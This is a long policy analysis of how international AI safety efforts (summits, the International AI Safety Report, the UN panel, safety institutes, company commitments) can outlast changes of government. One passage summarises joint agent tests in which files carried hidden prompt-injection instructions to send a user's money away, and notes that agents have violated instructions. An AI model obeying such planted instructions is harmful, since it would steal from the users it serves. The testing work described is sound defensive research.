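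| Proposal of January 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose hosts two years ahead | Partly adopted: the series has hosts through 2028, but Switzerland had only 16 months' notice |
| Regional turns with bids | No formal rule, though hosts have alternated between Europe and Asia |
| Troika and shared roadmap | Not adopted: each host still sets the agenda, though the Emirates will co-chair in Geneva |
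| Technical meetings between summits | Still a recommendation |
| Permanent core staff | Not adopted |

The alternation between Europe and Asia is probably a coincidence. It has given the series some of the variety the authors wanted, but no summit has yet taken place in Africa or the Americas.

India and Switzerland are also working together without a formal troika. ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Swiss ambassador in Delhi described a handover from Prime Minister Narendra Modi to President Guy Parmelin. On 1 December 2026, officials and researchers from both countries met in Bengaluru as part of the preparations, according to Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build*. They discussed shared computing resources, secure data and energy-efficient data centres, all subjects on which the two countries want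 to do business. Nothing in the account suggests that they reviewed promises from earlier summits.

Private groups are doing some of the work a secretariat would do. Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, has promised to track commitments from past and future summits. It also planned regular calls from the spring of 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts, according to its *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. ICT4Peace and GenAI Zürich held an invitation-only roundtable in April 2026 and sent the Swiss government a report on it, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*.

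No election can close these groups, so they offer continuity that the hosts do not. But they choose their own tasks and can stop when their money runs out, and governments do not have to show them confidential files. Partnership on AI also has companies among its partners, so it may have to judge the promises of organisations that support it.

### The plans for Geneva

The two-day summit in June 2027 will take place at Palexpo, an exhibition centre near Geneva's airport, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and keeping its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. NDTV reported that the summit will run back to back with AI for Good, the ITU's annual event on practical uses of AI.

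An election is unlikely to disrupt Switzerland's preparations for the summit. Several parties share the seven cabinet seats, and the presidency rotates among the cabinet's members every year, so Parmelin's term as president will end before the summit without any change of government. Parliament next elects the whole cabinet in December 2027. That election would matter more under a troika, because Switzerland would still have to help the Emirates prepare for the 2028 summit.

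Fabiola Gianotti, the cabinet's delegate, leads the preparations. She will help shape the summit's content, recruit senior participants and suggest results. From 2016 to 2025 she ran CERN, which depends on many governments and has lasted through many elections. Her appointment could help Switzerland build something lasting, but Switzerland appointed her for its own summit, and the Emirates will have no obligation to keep her or her team.

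The cabinet wants the summit to produce partnerships and initiatives that continue afterwards, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. But in September 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister who had spoken in July of stable processes, gave a Swiss audience a different main aim. He wanted to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Hosts have good reason to want both, but they can announce investments at a two-day summit more easily than they can build a lasting process.

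To save money, the Swiss cabinet decided against a meeting of heads of state and government and will mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI. It also wants companies to pay part of the CHF 6 million cost, according to Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf*. The leaders' absence could weaken the results, since Velasco and colleagues credit leaders' attendance with helping negotiators secure commitments at earlier summits. But the ministers may know the subject better, and delegations of equal rank would avoid the mixed signals that Velasco and colleagues saw when some countries sent leaders and others sent officials.

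PCtipp reports that, under the sponsorship rules, a financial contribution gives no influence over the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* words this more loosely, as no "undue influence". Either version should stop a sponsor from buying a place on the agenda. It would be harder to stop organisers from avoiding a subject that might put sponsors off, such as a review of which AI companies have kept their promises.

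After the cabinet set this direction in August, members of all six groups in the lower house of parliament submitted a motion calling for more resources and an explicit goal, with global AI risks at the centre of the summit, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. They also want verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Andrey, one of the sponsors, has since written in Inside IT that the cabinet hesitated at first but now recommends accepting the motion. Both chambers must pass the motion for it to bind the government.

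The motion could bring the summit closer to the series' original subject. Its support across all the groups also makes it more likely to outlast the next Swiss election. But it binds only Switzerland, and verifying results takes work after the summit. The plans the government published in August do not mention staff for that work.

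## Scientific assessments that continue when governments change

A summit host can change the subject of its meeting, but it has much less control over a report that scientists write to their own timetable. In a recurring scientific assessment, experts review the published research on a subject at regular intervals. New officials inherit a record of what the experts agreed and disagreed about. If the rules fix who writes the text and who has final say over it, officials do not have to negotiate this for each report, and a regular publication date means that nobody has to persuade a minister to start the next one.

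An assessment can also give governments a common vocabulary. Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a Brookings discussion in July 2026 said the same categories appear in Chinese AI law. The UN Scientific Panel has also adopted the Safety Report's term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that governments may have to act on AI before they have firm evidence of its risks. The UN example is weaker evidence than the Chinese one that the vocabulary has spread, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

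### How the International AI Safety Report works

On 2 November 2023 the countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Britain also promised to set up the secretariat, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The plan was for one report before the next summit, with no dates set for later reports.

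In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for producing the report. The chair decides the scope and picks the writers, who summarise existing research and may cite work that has not been peer-reviewed. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice to comment on drafts. The secretariat collects the comments. The chair seeks consensus and makes the decision if there is none. Panel members who still disagree can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

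*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, notes that Ireland's representative thought the interim report's general tone was "excessively negative". The report recorded this as a dissent, but the Irish government could not make the writers change the tone.

A new government can replace its adviser, but it can't veto or rewrite the text. However, this arrangement gives one person a great deal of power, and the rules contain no procedure for replacing him.

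Yi Zeng was China's nominee to the advisory panel for the first full edition. The writers finished it on 5 December 2024, a month before he published his proposal for an AI Safety Process, so he had recently taken part in work quite close to the scientific side of what he proposed.

| Edition | Published | British government | Countries with a nominee on the advisory panel | United States among them |
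|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Sunak, Conservative | 30 | Yes |
| First full edition | January 2025 | Starmer, Labour | 30 | Yes |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | Starmer, Labour | 29 | No |

The UN and the European Union had representatives on the panel for all three editions, and the OECD did for the last two. Nominating an adviser shows that a government was willing to take part, but it is weak backing because the report does not claim to represent any government's views.

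Britain changed government in July 2024, between the report's first two publications, but this did little harm. The full edition came out a month later than the rules required, in time for the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, wrote its foreword. An Indian minister wrote one for the next edition, so each new summit host has publicly associated itself with the report.

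The contributors also provided continuity. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists ten secretariat staff, eight at Britain's AI Safety Institute and two at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Five of them also worked on the 2026 edition, as did 13 of the 28 members of the original writing group. Enough people returned to preserve knowledge of how the previous edition was produced, while leaving room for new contributors.

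A yearly report can go out of date before it appears. After the writers had finished the 2025 edition, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were well above any earlier model's. Bengio had to add a note at the front asking readers to bear this in mind. Later in 2025, he began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, came out in October and covered new capabilities and their risks. The second came out in November and covered safeguards and risk management.

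So far, full editions of the report have appeared shortly before summits, and the rules also tie reviews of the advisory panel's membership to summits. This was convenient while the summits were less than a year apart, but the gaps have since grown. If the summits ended, the report would lose its deadline and its audience of ministers. It would be safer to set the publication date independently of the summits.

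### The American withdrawal from the Safety Report

The Trump administration did not immediately withdraw from the Safety Report. When the first full edition came out nine days after the inauguration, the advisory panel included a Commerce Department official from the Biden administration. In July 2025 a different Commerce official held the American seat, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list. The new administration had therefore either nominated someone or at least allowed the department to keep its seat.

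By February 2026, the United States was no longer on the list of countries in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though every other country from the previous edition remained. Bengio said the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It's unclear whether officials objected to the text or were pulling back from international agreements, as the United States was doing elsewhere that winter.

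The withdrawal had little visible effect on the writing. Scientists at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other American universities still contributed. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts, which OpenAI had not done a year earlier. The Safety Report mainly lost a channel into the American government. That loss may matter more than any effect on the writing, because the report is meant to inform governments and most of the leading AI companies are American.

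### What a British withdrawal would cost

Britain would be much harder to replace. Its institute supplied nine of the 14 secretariat staff for the 2026 edition. They recruit the writers, convene the advisers and deal with about 30 governments. Pouget and colleagues also credit the institute's knowledge of advanced AI with significantly improving the report, and think the UN would struggle to reproduce that knowledge.

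Parts of the International AI Safety Report's operation could survive without British support. Bengio and the five Mila staff could carry on, and the writers work for universities and research groups that Britain does not control. Britain owns the copyright, but it published the 2026 edition under an open licence, so another organisation could reuse the text. Britain has also moved the report from the government's website to a separate one. A successor would still need money and a reason for governments to engage with it.

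Britain has agreed with the other countries to provide the secretariat until they find "a suitable long-term international home", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition still had the same two homes. The arrangement depends on one government's goodwill, and a new prime minister who wanted the institute to concentrate on national security could end it in an ordinary budget round. Andy Burnham seems unlikely to do this, as he has offered other countries the institute's expertise, but his successors may feel differently.

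### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN Scientific Panel does not depend on one government in the same way, because the General Assembly created it. The search for members covered 140 countries, and the 40 chosen come from 37 of them, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

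The United States ceased to be represented on the Safety Report's advisory panel when its government lost interest. The two Americans on the UN panel, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve as individuals and can stay until their terms end.

The UN's scientific panel on AI launched its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance met to discuss it. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers a wider range of topics than the Safety Report. It describes how AI helps radiologists find breast cancer earlier and how health workers in poor areas use AI tools in local languages. It also warns that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI agents have already violated their instructions.

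The panel intends to update its findings during the year. Tanner and colleagues expect briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing governance instruments work, before the next annual report in 2027.

### Why neither report recommends policies

Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's evidence. The Assembly's resolution had already ruled them out, and the Safety Report has the same rule.

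The rule helps continuity by separating the science from any one government's programme. If the panel had recommended licences for advanced AI, a new government that opposed licensing would have had a reason to attack the whole report. Without such recommendations, governments with opposite policies can cite the same findings. The disadvantage is that a government can praise the science and do nothing, without rejecting any advice.

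It is also hard to describe risks without implying that somebody should reduce them. The panel writes that the "rapid, unchecked deployment" of AI presents considerable risks, and an administration that wants rapid deployment will read that as criticism. The American decision not to back the 2026 Safety Report shows that leaving out recommendations does not guarantee support.

### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

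A week after the UN report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether the panel is as independent as its name implies. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that readers have no way to check the panel's independence, though they do not accuse anyone of having captured it.

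Part of the complaint concerns money and personal interests. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. But it does not disclose the amounts or any conditions attached, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

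Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel handled disagreement and evidence. The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as agreement, yet it presented a "broad consensus" and noted only that members need not endorse every point. It warned that many safety assessments come from the companies that build the systems, then relied heavily on evidence from those companies and from groups close to them. They suspect that the panel's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophe reflects the research interests of prominent members.

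UN members disagreed over how independent the panel should be from governments when they negotiated its terms. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel works and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

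A disclaimer in the preliminary report states that the panel "exercised full discretion" over the content and that members do not represent their governments. António Guterres also called the panel "fully independent" when he launched the report (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). These assurances only partly answer Tucker and colleagues, who asked for procedures.

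The critics have a strong case on disclosure, which other scientific bodies manage routinely. Their criticism of the report's priorities is more debatable. At least three of the report's eight main findings concern the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries or the unequal capacity to shape it, and another concerns human rights. Inequality is not a side issue in the report, though readers who care most about it may still want more.

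Two proposed remedies would protect the panel from elections as well as from donors. Tucker and colleagues want governments to pay into a common fund, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular product. A new German or Spanish government could then stop paying without ending a specific piece of work. Tucker and colleagues also want a barrier between the panel and its secretariat, which is based in a UN office with its own policy aims. The panel cannot make either change alone, because member states and the UN Secretariat control its money and staff.

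### The IPCC as a precedent

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has produced assessments since 1990 and gives governments a large role in the process. Scientists in three working groups write long reports based on peer-reviewed research. Representatives of the 195 member governments then approve each summary for policymakers line by line. The panel selects new author teams for each report, so the work does not depend on particular scientists, and no administration's nominees stay permanently.

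Line-by-line approval commits a government in a way that an advisory panel does not. When a new minister doubts the findings, officials can point out that their country accepted every sentence of the summary. But a full IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years, and Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to get agreement. Tucker and colleagues regard government approval as the IPCC's most serious independence problem.

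American policy towards the IPCC has changed several times with the presidency:

- In 2002 George W. Bush's administration backed Rajendra Pachauri of India against the sitting chair, Robert Watson, after a memo from the oil company ExxonMobil had suggested replacing Watson. Pachauri won. Five years later the panel nonetheless expressed more confidence than before that human activity was warming the planet.
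- In 2017 Donald Trump's first administration moved to end American contributions, and Emmanuel Macron promised that Europe would cover the shortfall. The following year American delegates still joined in approving the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, while stating that this did not mean they endorsed its findings.
- In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, the American delegation stayed away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China. NASA also ended its contract for staff who supported one of the working groups. The other governments agreed outlines for the next three main reports but could not settle the deadlines. American universities and scientific societies organised their own nominations of authors.

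Trump then included the IPCC in the withdrawals he ordered in January 2026. The IPCC has outlasted each of these changes, partly because other governments were willing to fund it and its authors mostly worked for universities and research institutes. Less reassuringly, the other governments could not agree on deadlines in Hangzhou even with the Americans absent.

The IPCC's assessment cycle, typically six years, would be too slow for AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would double at least ten times between assessments.

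### The Carnegie proposal and what governments built

Pouget and colleagues concluded in August 2024 that no single assessment could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to most of the world's governments. Peer review slows a report down, a wide membership makes it harder to agree on a subject, and companies own the most recent data. The paper drew on a July workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. When it appeared, only the interim version of the Safety Report was out, and UN members were still negotiating over a panel.

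They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a slow, broad one and involve governments closely in writing it, as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would write a faster one every year on the risks of advanced AI, with a permanent home outside the UN.

| Part of the plan | Carnegie proposal, August 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN report | Broad subject, a cycle of several years, governments closely involved | Broad subject, every year, experts decide the text |
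| Independent report | Advanced AI, at least yearly, scientists decide the text | As proposed, with two short updates in 2025 |
| Home of the independent report | A permanent international organisation | Britain's institute and Mila |
| Links between the two | A written agreement, shared advisers, joint events | A shared chair and several shared experts |

The independent report is close to the proposal but lacks a permanent home. The UN report is quite different and is more like those of UNSCEAR, a UN committee on radiation whose scientists write reports that governments may comment on but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues thought that model would work less well for AI, which changes faster than radiation science and affects far more economic and military interests.

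Governments now have two assessments that experts control, but none that they have negotiated themselves. This makes both reports quicker to produce. It also means that no government has committed itself to the findings, so a new administration has no commitment to reject and little reason to feel bound by them.

Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts for the independent report. They thought the OECD had the strongest record with this kind of work but saw its limited membership as a drawback. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive but often had to raise money project by project.

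The third candidate was the network of safety institutes, which the paper rated "strong" on robustness, meaning that political disputes among its members were unlikely to distort the work. That rating now looks too high, given what happened to the American institute in 2025, though the paper also warned that domestic politics might stop some institutes from contributing. The network would probably still produce a competent report, but it now looks poorly suited to protecting one from the effects of elections.

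Getting data from companies remains difficult wherever the report is based. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect confidential test results and pass on anonymous summaries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed the more direct approach of including up to three experts with ties to industry in each of the UN panel's working groups. That would bring in current knowledge but raise more doubts about independence.

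### Whether two reports are better than one

The case for keeping both reports is that they are unlikely to fail for the same political reason. Britain could stop funding the Safety Report, or the General Assembly could let the UN panel lapse, without affecting the other. If either report ended, governments would still have a recent assessment and a group of scientists who knew how to write the next one.

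The Safety Report and the UN panel have separate legal origins but share several people. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-leads the panel. At least four more of the panel's 40 members have worked on the Safety Report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers. Sharing people helps the two groups avoid misunderstandings, and Pouget and colleagues recommended it. But a scandal involving Bengio, or his retirement, would affect both groups at once. A government that distrusted his views on catastrophic risk would have the same reason to dismiss both groups' reports.

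Duplication is a smaller worry. The 2026 Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN panel's work. The UN panel has not made a matching cut and still covers cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Some overlap is useful, because two groups that examine the same evidence may catch each other's mistakes. But it burdens small governments, which must read and comment on both groups' work with few specialists.

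Conflicting findings could do more damage. In February 2026 the Safety Report stated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In July the UN panel put the weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. Five months of growth and different definitions could explain the gap, and no policy depends on it. A similar gap in estimates of how soon AI could help a novice make a biological weapon would matter more, because a government that wanted to delay action could cite the later date.

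The two groups could reduce this risk by agreeing on definitions and publishing a short explanation whenever their estimates differ. They should not have to agree on the estimates. Pouget and colleagues warn that pressure to harmonise findings would threaten the independent report's freedom. It would also remove much of the reason for a second report.

Appointing separate leaders would do more for continuity than any of this. The last public commitment from Britain and its partners kept Bengio as chair of the Safety Report only for 2025, but he also chaired the 2026 edition. If he gave up one of the two posts while he could still advise his successor, the handover would be fairly easy. Without a rule for choosing that successor, the decision may fall to whichever British government is in office when he leaves.

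## Safety institutes, companies, scientists and civil society

Most of the people who test, build, study or campaign about AI systems keep their jobs when a government changes, so they could continue work on AI safety under the next one. This continuity is much of the appeal of the "community-driven" process that Zeng proposes. None of these groups can provide it alone, because each lacks something that only a government or another group can supply.

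| Group | What it can carry through a change of government | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes | Test methods, trained staff and contacts abroad | Refuse new instructions from ministers |
| Companies | The models, internal test results and a lot of money | Check themselves credibly or hold rivals to the same limits |
| Scientists | Knowledge, and personal trust between rival countries | Commit a government or inspect unreleased models |
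| Civil society | Public pressure and a record of past promises | Obtain confidential files or a vote at a summit |

### From the Seoul statement to the institute network

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network for the science of AI safety (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join separately, while Kenya joined without having signed it.

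The network's mission statement covers research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It imposes no duties, since members only "plan" to cooperate and "may" test models together. A new government therefore has no obligations to withdraw from, and its institute can keep taking part even when ministers have other priorities.

China is not a member of the network. It also declined to sign the Seoul summit's main declaration, although it had signed the one at Bletchley, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). LaRivee thought a purely technical mandate might allow Chinese experts to take part in the network. But the membership has not changed since the launch, and in February 2025 Chinese institutions formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leaving China out probably makes it easier for the members to trust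 each other. But it also gives the network's methods less weight with the Chinese companies that build some of the world's most capable models.

At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December. Like the American and British institutes before it, the network dropped "safety" from its title. The new name describes what its staff were already doing and is easier to defend in a capital where the word "safety" has become unwelcome.

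The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, and companies and civil society groups joined the institutes there. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed the United States as a member. It also announced the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, on how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The guidance builds on a document from NIST, so American technical work can reach the other members even when American staff don't take part in joint tests.

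### What the joint tests found

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot exercise in November 2024. Two larger exercises followed in 2025.

In February 2025 Singapore led a test of whether two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handle dangerous requests as safely in other languages as in English. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts into nine languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked its grades.

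Safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, generally within about 10 to 15 per cent. In Kiswahili, Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues treat the results as indicative, because most languages had one test run and few human graders.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

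Singapore's part tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a batch of tweets to post that included a password. The agents used simulated tools, so they could do no real damage.

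One agent passed about 46 per cent of its tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. These rates partly reflect a lack of skill, because an agent also failed if it could not finish a harmless task, which happened in about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English. A lack of skill can also make an agent look safer than it is. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often completed only part of a harmful task because they could not operate the translated tools. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

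The exercise was mainly meant to improve test methods, and its findings about those methods are more solid. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent, usually because the model was more lenient. In the cyberattack tests, faults in the test environment appeared in 13 per cent of one agent's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One set of instructions gave the wrong file name, which spoiled four attempts out of ten. An institute that overlooked such faults could tell its government that a model was less capable of cyberattacks than it was.

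### Why technical work can outlast political language

Joint tests don't need a minister's signature and cost little compared with a summit. They also give each participant results it can use at home, such as evidence on how models behave in its own language. The people who do the work are mostly researchers and civil servants, and a new government rarely has reason to replace them.

South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government had co-hosted the Seoul summit, in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the opposing party won the election in June. All seven South Koreans who contributed to the language tests also contributed to the agent tests, and overall 33 of the 46 people named in the first report appear in the second. The later team learned from the earlier exercise, using two grading models instead of one and keeping the models' verdicts out of the human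 graders' main worksheet to avoid influencing them.

The South Korean institute was still working with its partners a year after the election. In June 2026, it and the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published a joint evaluation of how agents expose sensitive data during ordinary use, a problem they had noticed in the third exercise.

This evidence comes from one country, and Lee's government did not object to AI testing. The American institute also kept testing, but its new leaders saw less value in doing so with others. Technical cooperation seems to survive an indifferent government much better than one that objects to it.

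The network's joint testing has also slowed. It published three exercises in about eight months, but a review of its work in November 2026 found no later ones (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). The members may have turned to writing guidance or found it harder to agree on what to test.

Adan and colleagues also examined who did what in each exercise. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of them. The same is true of Canada, so national income does not fully explain the division of work.

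Singapore helped to lead all three exercises and Britain at least two, so if either government withdrew its institute, the remaining members would lose much of the practical knowledge of how to run them. They would not have to start again, though, because Singapore's testing software is open-source, the prompts from the language tests are public, and Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and the EU's AI Office have all run some tests themselves.

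### What a law could add

Ministers set up most of the institutes by administrative decision. A law could define an institute's tasks, require it to publish its findings and give its director a fixed term. A new government would then need a legislative vote to change any of this.

South Korea's AI Basic Act authorises the science minister to run the safety institute and lists the institute's tasks. Parliament passed it in December 2024 with votes from both main parties, and it took effect in January 2026. Lee's party therefore backed the institute before he became president, and that support may have protected it as much as the law's text did.

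Committees in both chambers of the US Congress approved bills in 2024 to write the American institute into law, but Congress passed neither before its term ended. If either had become law, the Trump administration could not have rewritten the institute's mission by press release. The administration could still have chosen a sympathetic director, asked for a smaller budget and kept staff away from meetings abroad.

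A law can also give an institute access to models that it would otherwise have to request from developers. Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand information from developers, test their models and fine those that refuse.

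A duty to publish would need exceptions. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. A government could misuse such an exception to hide an embarrassing result, so someone outside the institute would have to review what the institute withheld.

### The companies' promises in Seoul

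Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Others joined later, bringing the total to 20 by February 2025, when the British government last updated its list.

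Each company promised to assess the risks of its most powerful models, to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. The companies had to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets them change their approach later if they explain the reasons in public.

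Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published such a framework before the summit. In early 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, included 11, although xAI's was only a draft. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the 20 signatories still had none, so 12 had one. Eight companies therefore published their first framework in the ten months around the deadline, and about one more did in the next eight months.

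The Paris deadline evidently helped, even though the French hosts took little interest in the subject. After it passed, the remaining companies faced much less pressure. None of the three Chinese signatories covered by that paper (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) had published a framework.

The quality of the frameworks is a separate problem. Shortly after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria that drew on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and the scores were low. Stelling and colleagues allow that this may be natural in such a young field, but they found many promises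 too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

The companies made their commitments to the governments of Britain and South Korea, and voters in both countries replaced those governments within 13 months. LaRivee had suggested that the institute network's first meeting include a full report on the companies' safety projects, but the mission statement from that meeting does not mention the commitments. Since then, private groups have done most of the public checking on whether the companies are keeping their commitments.

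Companies can change their safety commitments without a change of government. Anthropic, which had published one of the first safety frameworks, rewrote it in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

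It is debatable whether this broke the Seoul commitments, in which companies may revise their approach but also promise not to develop a model whose risks they cannot control. Anthropic's reasoning points to a real limit on what one company can do. If it stops and its rivals continue, it falls behind and the world may be no safer. A promise that binds all the leading developers would solve that problem, but competitors cannot easily enforce one on each other.

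Laws may now keep the frameworks in place. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly includes them in reporting requirements. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A voluntary promise at a summit thus helped create a practice that legislators could later make compulsory. Yoshua Bengio had argued in Seoul that voluntary commitments would need regulation behind them, according to Computer Weekly.

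### Scientists from rival countries

Scientists can keep talking when their governments have little contact. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, senior researchers from China and Western countries met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. Participants have included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton of Canada, Stuart Russell of the United States and Andrew Yao of China. The series continued through the changes of government in London and Washington.

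At the Beijing meeting, the scientists agreed on several "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek to increase its own power, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. In Shanghai they called for red lines that countries could verify. These statements give officials on both sides a text that respected scientists from their own country have accepted, but no government has to act on them.

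*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more practical. It divides AI safety research into assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems after release. It came out of an April 2025 conference of about 100 researchers from 11 countries, including staff of leading American companies and of Chinese universities. Bengio and Xue Lan are two of its authors.

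Its main argument is that rivals can share some safety research without losing an advantage. A better way to detect that a model is deceiving its operators helps every developer and does little to make anyone's model more powerful. Other safety research is harder to share, because a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. The list of priorities can still guide funders and laboratories for years, even when governments change.

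Singapore's government hosted the conference, and the same party has governed Singapore since 1959. Scientists may not find such a dependable host elsewhere. They also need visas and travel money, and Chinese scientists need their government to tolerate the contact. A scientist who depends on state funding may hesitate to criticise that state's policy in a joint statement.

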